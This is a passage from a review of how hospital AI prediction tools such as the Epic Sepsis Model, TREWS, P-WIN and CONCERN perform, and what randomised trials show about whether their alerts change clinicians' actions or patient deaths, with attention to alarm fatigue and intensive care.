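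Habit could make clinicians rely on AI more, as months of success lead to complacency, or less, as alarm fatigue sets in. The experiments do not reproduce either situation, because they need frequent errors to measure how clinicians respond. At Imperial, a third of the recommendations were dangerous. Seeing two outrageous doses in an hour gives a doctor good reason to stay alert, whereas seeing one in a year, after hundreds of sensible ones, may not. Repeated exposure can also blur a comparison within an experiment. In the 2026 sepsis study, the case without AI came at a random point, so physicians made many of their "unaided" decisions just after working with the software.

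Realism is the hardest of these differences to judge. The Imperial experiment gave participants a patient to examine and a nurse, played by a researcher, who argued with them. The other experiments described the patient in text or a recorded report. None of them followed a patient over several rounds of treatment, so doctors could not see that a drug was failing and change the treatment. Participants were nearly all doctors, with some nurse practitioners and physician assistants. No bedside nurses took part, although they handle most alerts.

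Clinicians might be more or less careful with AI advice when treating real patients, because they have more reason to be careful but also more distractions. The volunteers knew that researchers were studying how they used AI, and that alone may have made them more cautious. One physician in the 2026 sepsis study wrote that the AI led them to spend more time on the patient because it felt as if somebody was watching and judging the decision.

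## Monitoring systems observed in daily hospital use

To see how staff behave once alerts have become routine, researchers have to study hospitals that already use the software. Because nobody knows beforehand which alerts are right, researchers check the records afterwards to see which patients fell ill after an alert and, less often, how staff responded.

### Alarm fatigue from ordinary monitors

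Alarm fatigue also occurs without AI. A conventional monitor sounds whenever a measurement crosses a preset limit, and many of these alarms need no response. An international standard calls an alarm actionable if staff should intervene within a certain time to prevent or reverse a decline. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* cites this definition and earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of ICU alarms met it.

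Estimates of the number of alarms vary widely. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 a day for each adult ICU patient, and as many as 1,503. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version*, a paper on an alarm fatigue questionnaire, cites 100 to 400 a day per bed. For a nurse with two patients, 100 a day per patient would mean an alarm about every seven minutes, and 820 would mean more than one a minute. Units probably differ in their equipment and alarm limits, and researchers probably differ in what they count as an alarm.

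Sources agree more closely on the share of alarms that staff could safely ignore, which they put at roughly 80% to 99%. But these figures combine false alarms, such as one for a stopped heart when a wire has come loose, with accurate but unimportant ones, such as one for a brief dip in oxygen that corrects itself. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* calls both kinds "false" and cites a children's hospital with 5,300 alarms a day, 95% of them false. It identifies alarm limits that don't suit the patient's condition as the main cause. For example, if a patient with chronic lung disease normally has an oxygen level of 89%, an alarm set to sound below 90% will go off all night.

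Nurses can't ignore the noise. If a patient's monitors produce 820 alarms a day and 80% need no action, about seven an hour still need a response. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* describes slower responses to life-threatening alarms and, in some cases, no response. Staff also turn the volume down or switch alarms off. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* adds that alarms from different patients can sound together, so the nurse has to choose between them.

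Predictive software adds alerts that are harder to dismiss safely. A nurse who hears a heart-rate alarm can look at the patient and the trace and often tell within seconds whether the alarm is real. A warning about the next twelve hours may be correct even if the patient looks no different.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented case of a predictive alert in wide use is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals, released it in 2018. The first version combined items from the patient's record in a weighted sum and gave a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chose the threshold above which an alert appeared. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, more than half of US hospitals used the model.

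Independent researchers published a large test of the model only in 2021, using records from Michigan's own hospital. According to a summary by the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the test covered 38,455 hospital stays from ten months in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, although it generated alerts for 18% of all patients.

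*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (Fierce Healthcare) reports that the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%, so about seven out of eight flagged patients did not have sepsis. The model added little to what staff already knew, because patients whom it flagged and a clinician had missed made up only 7% of sepsis cases.

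Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, but was not wrong. He considered that definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Hospitals assign billing codes to a whole stay, so the codes are a poor guide to whether a warning came in time.

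### Alerts that echo the clinician's suspicion

A warning is most useful before staff have noticed the problem. Researchers who test sepsis software usually count every prediction made before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. By then a doctor may have suspected sepsis for hours and ordered tests or antibiotics. Those orders go into the record, where the software can use them.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered for the first Epic model. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff already suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. The researchers then scored the model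 three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions:

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUROC is no better than random guessing, so before staff had acted, the model could not tell who would develop sepsis.

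Part of this drop is to be expected, because the record holds less information early in a stay and any model would do worse. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they left out the later predictions, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Less data therefore seems to explain much of the last drop in the table, and reliance on clinicians' orders some of the rest. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports Epic's reply that other organisations with different workflows had published on the model's benefits for patients.

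An alert that follows from a doctor's suspicion gives that doctor no independent evidence. Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient, puts the chance of sepsis at 30% and orders a blood culture. An alert then appears. If the alert came from measurements the doctor had not considered, and had the sensitivity and specificity found in 2021, it would be about twice as likely in a patient with sepsis as in one without. The doctor should then raise the estimate to about 45%. But if the software raised its score because of the culture order, the alert would have appeared whether or not the patient had sepsis, and the estimate should stay at 30%. A doctor who mistakes such an alert for independent evidence will become too confident that the patient has sepsis.

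The same information can still help a colleague who doesn't have it. In *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model on clinicians' worries, as expressed in 1.5 million pager messages about ward patients at one US hospital. They removed messages from the three hours before an emergency so that the model could not rely on reports that one was already under way. In predicting deterioration over the next 12 hours, the model had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.77 for Epic's general deterioration score and 0.80 for the two combined. The two scores were only moderately correlated, which suggests that the messages held information missing from the measurements. The model was intended for a rapid response team elsewhere in the hospital, who would learn much more from the result than a nurse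 who had sent the message.

### The revised Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version at four US health systems, on 227,091 hospital visits. Both versions scored the same patients, but staff received alerts only from the new one. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

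| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value, per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose positive predictive value was 7% to 14%. It also seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicion. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases the new version caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before such an order, depending on the site.

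The 60% figure is generous because it leaves out some sepsis cases. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If the model gives no usable warning for any of them, it catches about 42% of all sepsis cases there. The definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order both could help to turn a false alert into a true one in the records. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

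The positive predictive value also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, not yet peer-reviewed) reports both counts for the same 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The hospitals had not tuned the model, and staff did not see its scores. When counted by patient, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. When counted by prediction, about 4% of positive scores were followed by sepsis within eight hours, or 24 false positives for every true one. The second count is closer to what a nurse experiences, because each alert is a separate interruption.

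Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for several hours to reduce alert fatigue. In a simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, silencing them for eight hours lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that an early false alert can block a later, well-timed one.

The most relevant result for intensive care comes from *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), which tested the new version silently on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system. The AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The ICU figure is probably lower because many patients there already have failing organs and abnormal blood results from other causes, which make new sepsis harder to pick out. A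 hospital-wide figure will therefore overstate how well the model works in intensive care.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test of whether the model's accuracy depended on clinicians having already acted. Removing predictions made after a culture or antibiotic order made no difference under the definition of sepsis that Epic had used for training, because that definition dates sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics, which left few predictions to remove. Restricting the test to predictions made before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The new version therefore gives some warning before staff act, but less than the 0.89 suggests.

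### TREWS and the response to each alert

Researchers recorded what clinicians did with each alert from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University. None of these Epic studies did this. Wong and colleagues list TREWS among the research-led systems whose reported performance has generally been better than Epic's. A clinician who receives a TREWS alert opens a page in the patient's record and either confirms or dismisses the suspicion of sepsis.

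*Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) followed the system's use at five hospitals over two years. The system flagged 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases. A doctor or other senior clinician evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Emergency department staff and people who had dealt with an alert before were more likely to respond, so experience with the system did not simply cause alert fatigue. Among flagged patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic ordered a median of 1.85 hours sooner than the others.

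A companion study by the same group, *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022), covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

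The comparison may be confounded because clinicians decided which alerts to confirm quickly. They would confirm an alert soonest for a patient with a high fever and an obvious infection, who would probably have received antibiotics early anyway. Patients whose alerts they dismissed or left alone may have had unusual symptoms or several other illnesses, which make sepsis harder to recognise and to survive. A well-staffed shift will also answer alerts faster and give better care in other ways. A doctor who has already decided to treat may confirm the alert while ordering the drugs, in which case the decision to treat caused the confirmation. Statistical adjustment removes only recorded differences. To learn whether the alerts themselves save lives, researchers have to compare similar patients with and without them, preferably in a randomised trial.

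Clinicians interviewed for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) described TREWS as a partner rather than a replacement for their own judgement. They came to trust it because they had experience with it, experts they respected endorsed it, and it left the decision to them. These accounts help to explain why staff responded to so many alerts, though they cannot show whether the responses were right.

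### P-WIN in a children's intensive care unit

Few studies follow a predictive system while it is in use in an ICU. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) followed one at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia from 7 January to 7 April 2026. Every 30 minutes, the software used 550 items from each child's record to estimate the risk of a critical event. Critical events were cardiac arrest requiring resuscitation, connection to a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs, an emergency dose of adrenaline, and an unplanned breathing tube. After each alert, the system sent no more alerts about that child for 12 hours.

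The unit treated 1,005 patients, and 62 of them had 99 events that counted in the analysis. The researchers compared P-WIN with a rule-based warning tool and with the staff's own list of high-risk children, which they drew up at meetings twice a day:

| | P-WIN | Rule-based tool | Staff meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events detected 1 to 24 hours ahead | 73% | 39% | 23% |
| Cardiac arrests detected, out of 10 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
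| Alerts per patient-day | 0.21 | 0.12 | – |
| Share of flagged admissions with a correctly predicted first event | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Share of individual alerts followed by an event | 4% | 3% | 10% |

P-WIN still detected 61% of events when Tweedy and colleagues raised its threshold until it produced no more alerts than the rule-based tool, so its extra detections did not come only from alerting more often. It also added few alerts by ICU standards. At 100 to 820 monitor alarms per patient a day, a nurse would hear roughly 500 to 4,000 monitor alarms for each P-WIN alert.

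But the 73% includes repeat events, and after a child's first emergency, staff already know that the child is in danger. P-WIN gave a warning 1 to 24 hours before the first event in 36 of the 62 admissions (58%). P-WIN also did worse early in a stay. The events it missed happened a median of 25 hours after admission, compared with 151 hours for those it detected. In some admissions it produced an alert about every 12 hours for three days before the first event. Such alerts may correctly identify a very sick child but not help staff decide when to act.

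The comparison with staff meetings is probably unfair to the staff, who used a broader idea of risk and acted on it. If they prevented an arrest, the records would show no event that the meeting could be credited with detecting. The remaining events would disproportionately be ones staff had not foreseen. Individual staff flags were also right more often than P-WIN's alerts (10% against 4%).

P-WIN may also miss more events in Black children than in white children. It detected 57% of events in Black children and 83% in white children. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few events the study could easily have missed a real difference.

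Nobody on the unit saw a P-WIN alert. The researchers stored the predictions on a separate computer, so the study provides no evidence on whether nurses would have answered the alerts or grown tired of them, or whether any child would have done better. Tweedy and colleagues write that P-WIN can improve detection "without increasing alert fatigue", but they counted alerts and did not measure fatigue. They acknowledge that a system whose alerts are correct 4% of the time may be unsuitable for interrupting staff with every alert, and suggest showing lower risks on a display and sending alerts only for the highest.

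### Ward systems and how the figures compare

Hospitals also use predictive software on ordinary wards to identify patients who may need intensive care. eCART is one of the most heavily tested of these programs. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the fifth version on the records of 1.8 million past admissions to 21 hospitals, and then on 205,946 new admissions as they happened. The AUROC was 0.83 in both tests. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared eCART based on these results, but only for use outside the ICU.

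eCART predicts death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. A transfer is partly a decision by staff, which depends on free beds and local habit as well as on the patient. When eCART correctly predicts a transfer, it may therefore have predicted what the doctors were going to do anyway.

ChartWatch, at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, has a similar purpose, and staff there do receive its warnings. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reports that a study by the hospital found 26% fewer unanticipated deaths on the general medicine ward. Deaths are a more important outcome than detection, but other changes on the ward could have contributed to the drop. The hospital's ICU doctors are developing a counterpart, AI Compass, which no ICU uses yet. They hope measurements taken every minute will reveal more than ward readings taken every four hours.

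| System | Setting | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Alert burden | Observed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, first version (2021 test) | One US academic hospital | 33% | 12% per stay | Alerts for 18% of patients | |
| Epic, second version (Wong and colleagues) | Four US health systems | 60%, set by the researchers | 13–26% per visit | 21–35 positive scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours | |
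| Epic, second version (Tuttle and colleagues) | Three US hospitals | 62% | 14.5% per stay, 4% per prediction | 24 false positive scores for each true one | Staff saw no alerts |
| TREWS | Five US hospitals | 82% | | | Clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those |
| P-WIN | One US children's ICU | 73% | 12% per admission, 4% per alert | 0.21 alerts per patient-day | Staff saw no alerts |
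| eCART, fifth version | Wards of 21 US hospitals | 52% or 39%, depending on the threshold | 9% or 14% per score | | |
| ChartWatch | Wards of one Canadian hospital | | | | |

The figures in the table cannot be used to rank the systems, because the systems predict different events in patients with different risks, and the same software looks better when measured per stay than per alert. TREWS has no entry for positive predictive value because a clinician's confirmation is a judgement made at the time and does not prove that the patient had sepsis. So the 62% of evaluated TREWS alerts that clinicians did not confirm could reflect good judgement about false alerts, alarm fatigue, or both.

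## Randomised trials of AI alerts on hospital wards and in intensive care

Clinicians at the TREWS hospitals chose which alerts to confirm, so their records cannot show whether the alerts saved lives. A randomised trial assigns alerts to patients or units by chance. The groups should otherwise be alike, so researchers can attribute a difference in deaths to the alerts. Trial results so far range from a third fewer deaths to no effect and possibly serious harm. One alert that failed to help patients was correct almost every time, so accuracy does not explain this range.

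### From a correct alert to a patient who benefits

An alert prevents a death only if it arrives in time, someone who can act believes it, that person does something they would not otherwise have done, and the action works. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 ward patients will die without an alert. The probabilities below are invented, and each applies only to the patients left from the row above.

| What has to happen | Assumed probability | Patients left, out of 100 |
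|---|---|---|
| The alert arrives in time | 60% | 60 |
| A clinician believes it | 50% | 30 |
| The clinician changes the treatment | 50% | 15 |
| The change prevents the death | 20% | 3 |

The alerts prevent 3% of the deaths (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03). If better software alerted clinicians in time for 90% of these patients instead of 60%, the alerts would still prevent only 4.5%. Even if every alert arrived in time and every clinician acted on it, the alerts could prevent no more than 20% of the deaths, because the treatment works only one time in five.

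Needless treatment can cancel a benefit this small. If false alerts led staff to treat 300 other patients needlessly, and the treatment killed one in a hundred of them, there would be three extra deaths. Such a small benefit is also hard to detect, because by the standard formula a trial would need about 1.7 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 1% to 0.97%.

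### Kidney alerts that were right and did not help

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter the blood. It causes no symptoms, so doctors detect it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up that appeared once a patient's creatinine had risen enough to meet the formal definition. The software applied a fixed rule and used no AI. Of the 6,030 patients in the trial, only 11 did not have kidney injury, all because of laboratory errors. The trial therefore tests almost entirely what happens after a correct alert. Creatinine rises only after the kidneys have begun to fail, however, so even a correct alert may come late.

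The trial ran at six hospitals of the Yale New Haven system in the United States from March 2018 to December 2019. The record system enrolled patients automatically and randomly assigned each one to alerts or usual care. Of these patients, 32% were in intensive care. Everyone who could place orders for a patient in the alert group saw a pop-up each time they opened the chart. Agreeing or disagreeing with the alert silenced it for 48 hours. Bedside nurses and pharmacists did not receive it.

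Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual care group had died, needed dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury. The relative risk (the rate with alerts divided by the rate without them) was 1.02 after allowing for differences between hospitals. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, was 0.93 to 1.13. At the low end of that range, the alerts would have prevented about 7% of these outcomes, less than the 20% the researchers had hoped for.

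Staff noticed the alerts but changed little in response. They listed kidney injury as a problem for 70% of patients in the alert group and 63% in the usual care group. Within a day, they had ordered a fluid drip for 38% of the alert group and 35% of the usual care group, and a urine test for 17% and 15%. They consulted a kidney specialist equally often in both groups. On balance, the alert changed the decision about fluids for about four patients in a hundred. Even if the fluid had halved those patients' risk, the overall rate would have fallen by only about 2%, too little for this trial to detect. Doctors also have no proven general treatment for kidney injury, because it has many causes.

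The overall death rate was 8.9% in both groups, but the results differed between hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 in the usual care group (8.6%), a relative risk of 1.82 (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72). At the four teaching hospitals, the relative risk was 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06).

Wilson and colleagues looked for a cause of the deaths, but extra fluid, signs of fluid overload, drugs, specialist consultations, the type of clinician who saw the pop-up and the number of other alerts did not explain them. They suggest that the alerts may have distracted doctors from more urgent problems or led them to do something unnecessary, perhaps for fear of being sued. Larger hospitals may also have had safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that the smaller ones lacked.

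Several facts suggest that the harm was real. The researchers had planned the comparison between hospitals before the alerts began at these two sites. Two years before the trial, 8.6% of patients with kidney injury there died, the same rate as in the usual care group. Adjusting for how ill the patients were reduced the relative risk to 1.58, but the confidence interval still excluded 1. However, the researchers grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results, and the comparison depends on 92 deaths. The difference amounts to one extra death for every 14 patients. A message that changed so few orders seems unlikely to have done that much harm, so some of the excess was probably due to chance. Wilson and colleagues ran the trial without patients' consent because they assumed that an informational alert carried minimal risk, and they write that this assumption proved wrong.

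Other trials of kidney alerts have also found little benefit. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, describes the first trial, at the University of Pennsylvania, which compared 1,201 patients with alerts to 1,192 without. Neither the patients' outcomes nor the doctors' actions differed between the groups. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, though kidney injury worsened less often and staff gave fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys.

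Tying alerts to a more specific action may help. MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022) describes a later randomised trial of more than 5,000 patients, which tested alerts for people taking a drug that could make their kidney injury worse. Doctors stopped more of these drugs, but only one subgroup of patients did better, which is weak evidence of a benefit.

Research on kidney alerts also shows that weaker study designs can mislead. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of ten non-randomised studies found that patients did better with alerts, whereas three randomised trials found less benefit and possibly harm. Hospitals still introduce AI on the basis of non-randomised evidence. Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index* reports that the death rate among high-risk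 patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after they began using Epic's general deterioration score, but other changes over the same period could have contributed.

### CONCERN: a score made from nurses' charting

The largest benefit comes from CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses), which estimates a patient's risk from the way nurses chart. For example, a ward nurse who normally records a patient's blood pressure every four hours might check it every hour one night because the patient seems slightly confused. If each reading is normal, a score that uses only vital signs would stay the same, but her worry would still show in the chart as more entries than usual, at unusual times.

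*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reads the time stamps on nurses' chart entries and counts the entries over 24 hours. A statistical model produces a score by comparing the counts with patterns that preceded deterioration in earlier patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* adds that the software also picks up expressions of concern in nurses' written notes. Staff see the result as a green, yellow or red mark that updates every hour.

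Like the model built on pager messages, CONCERN is designed to use what clinicians already suspect, so its score is more useful to a doctor than to the nurse. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, which sets out the theory behind CONCERN, points out that colleagues rarely read what nurses chart. A nurse could put a coloured sheet at the front of a paper chart, but electronic records have no equally visible substitute.

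The CONCERN trial covered about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units in two US health systems. The researchers randomised whole units because doctors who saw scores for only some of their patients might have watched the others differently. CONCERN ran in 28 acute care units and 9 ICUs, while 25 acute care units and 12 ICUs gave usual care. The trial excluded transplant and oncology units.

According to NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for doctors, 0.55% of patients in the CONCERN units died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients* reports a 35.6% lower risk of death. Hospital stays were 11.2% shorter, or more than half a day according to AMIA, the American association for medical informatics. The risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower.

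If the groups were about equal in size, these rates correspond to roughly 165 deaths with CONCERN and 285 without it. If every patient were independent, the confidence interval for the difference would be about 0.26 to 0.54 percentage points. The real uncertainty is greater because patients in the same unit share staff and routines. The usual care group also had more ICUs (12 against 9), where patients die more often, so the mix of units may explain part of the raw gap. The raw death rate was 42% lower with CONCERN, and the smaller figure of 35.6% may include an adjustment for such differences.

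Unanticipated transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9% in the CONCERN units. The trial's 2021 protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists such transfers among the bad outcomes that the researchers hoped to reduce. CU Anschutz instead presents the increase as a sign that staff moved patients in time, which is a reasonable reading given the fall in deaths. In a commentary for doctors, Liu advises hospitals to increase ICU capacity before they introduce such a system.

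The benefit is surprisingly large. Preventing 36% of deaths would require each of the four steps in the chain to succeed about 77% of the time. Charting alone does not seem to predict well enough for that. Wan and colleagues used it to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead in the records of 63,285 American ICU patients. The AUROC was 0.67, the same as for a simple score made from vital signs. A model that combined the two reached 0.71 and caught 28% of the patients who died or had an arrest. If CONCERN caught no more than that, it could not prevent 36% of deaths by detection alone.

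CONCERN may predict better than that test suggests, because it also uses the time of day and recalculates its score every hour. Wan and colleagues write that the training, the visual display and the way hospitals introduced the system may also have contributed to the results. A dashboard that makes nurses' worries visible could encourage them to speak up about patients the model rates as low risk. A hospital that bought the algorithm without the training might see a smaller benefit.

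*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes another trial, in which software read hospital patients' heart tracings and warned doctors which patients had a high risk of dying. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients and met its primary outcome.

### Sepsis alerts and the time to treatment

An alert has a better chance of helping with sepsis, because doctors have an effective treatment and delay is dangerous. The largest of these trials, SCREEN, ran on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia from 2019 to 2021. Its alert used a simple bedside score instead of machine learning. According to the protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it.

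All the wards began with the alerts hidden from staff, and every two months five more wards, in random order, started showing them. In this stepped-wedge design, every ward eventually gets the system, but the periods with alerts come later on average than those without. The trial ran through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so its analysis had to separate the effect of the alerts from large changes in patients and care. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that, among 60,055 patients, fewer died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts. Patients with an alert were more likely to have a lactate test and an order for intravenous fluid.

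Fluid orders also rose in the kidney trial, but patients did no better. Fluid is part of the usual treatment for sepsis but helps only some patients with kidney injury, so the same response to an alert can save lives in one condition and do nothing in another.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two smaller trials in emergency departments. In one, with 598 sepsis patients at a single hospital, the system also notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Over the next 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the group without alerts.

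In the other trial, of 574 sepsis patients at a Thai hospital, a machine learning alert raised the share who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The Thai staff were already fast, so even a very accurate model (AUROC 0.93) could save little time. The American hospital had more room for improvement, and its alert also went to someone who could help get the drug to the patient.

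*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review of nursing research, summarises a further trial, a stepped-wedge study by Scott and colleagues, which found that an alert had no effect. The alert used two machine learning models to predict septic shock, the stage of sepsis at which blood pressure becomes dangerously low. Clinicians gave the intended early treatment to 39.0% of patients in one group and 38.9% in the other, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.07, where 1 again means no difference. The time to antibiotics did not change materially either. Because the alert had not altered treatment, it had no way to help patients, and the number who went into shock did not change materially.

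### Whether staff followed the alerts

Most of these trials recorded some sign of how staff responded:

| Trial | Where | Effect on patients | Sign that staff acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney alert (Wilson and colleagues) | Six US hospitals, wards and ICUs | None overall: relative risk 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) | Slightly more fluid orders and urine tests |
| CONCERN | 53 acute care units and 21 ICUs | Deaths 0.55% against 0.95% | More transfers to intensive care |
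| SCREEN | 45 wards | Fewer deaths in hospital within 90 days | More lactate tests and fluid orders |
| Alert with pharmacist notification | One emergency department | 1.6 more days alive and out of hospital | Antibiotics about 42 minutes sooner |
| Thai sepsis alert | One emergency department | | 8 percentage points more patients treated within an hour |
| Septic shock alert (Scott and colleagues) | Several sites | No material effect on shock | No change in early treatment |

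These measures show whether alerts changed what staff did on average, but not whether staff relied on them appropriately. If an alert led to extra fluid for 40 patients, the average would be the same whether all 40 needed it or none did. In a trial with silent alerts in the comparison group, researchers could ask specialists who did not know which alerts staff had seen to review a sample from both groups. The researchers could then count how many good and bad decisions the visible alerts had added.

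### How much of this applies to intensive care

CONCERN included 21 ICUs, but most of its patients must have been on ordinary wards, so its overall result is mainly evidence about wards. In the ICU records that Wan and colleagues used, 4.9% of patients died. If ICU patients in the trial died at a similar rate, they made up at most a fifth of the usual care group, even if nobody died on the ordinary wards.

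The benefit may not carry over to intensive care. If CONCERN saved lives partly because staff moved patients to intensive care sooner, patients already there could not gain in that way. Ward staff are also more likely to learn something new from an alert. Critical Care Reviews notes in its summary of SCREEN that decline on a ward can be subtle and that staff may chart only intermittently. An ICU nurse with one or two patients is more likely to have seen the problem already, and has many more alarms to deal with. But ICU staff can start most treatments within minutes, so they are more likely to act on an alert when it does give them new information.

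The kidney trial gives more direct evidence, because 1,923 of its patients were in intensive care when they entered it. In a planned separate analysis of these patients, Wilson and colleagues found much the same effect as in other patients, with no clear benefit. But the alert reported an injury that had already occurred, so the result may not apply to software that predicts one.

The kidney and septic shock alerts did little to move clinicians from belief to action. Software that proposes a specific treatment could help more, but Berkhout and colleagues found no such software in clinical use in intensive care by mid-2024.

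Trials are more practical in intensive care because deaths are more common there. If 10% of patients die instead of 1%, the number of patients needed in each group to detect the 3% benefit in the invented example falls from 1.7 million to about 155,000. That is still about five times as many as CONCERN had in each group, and a trial that randomised whole units would need more.

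## What intensive care staff say about trusting AI

Researchers have used surveys, interviews and focus groups to ask staff why they act on some alerts and not others. Most participants had little or no experience of AI at work, so their answers are largely expectations.

### Less trust for sicker patients

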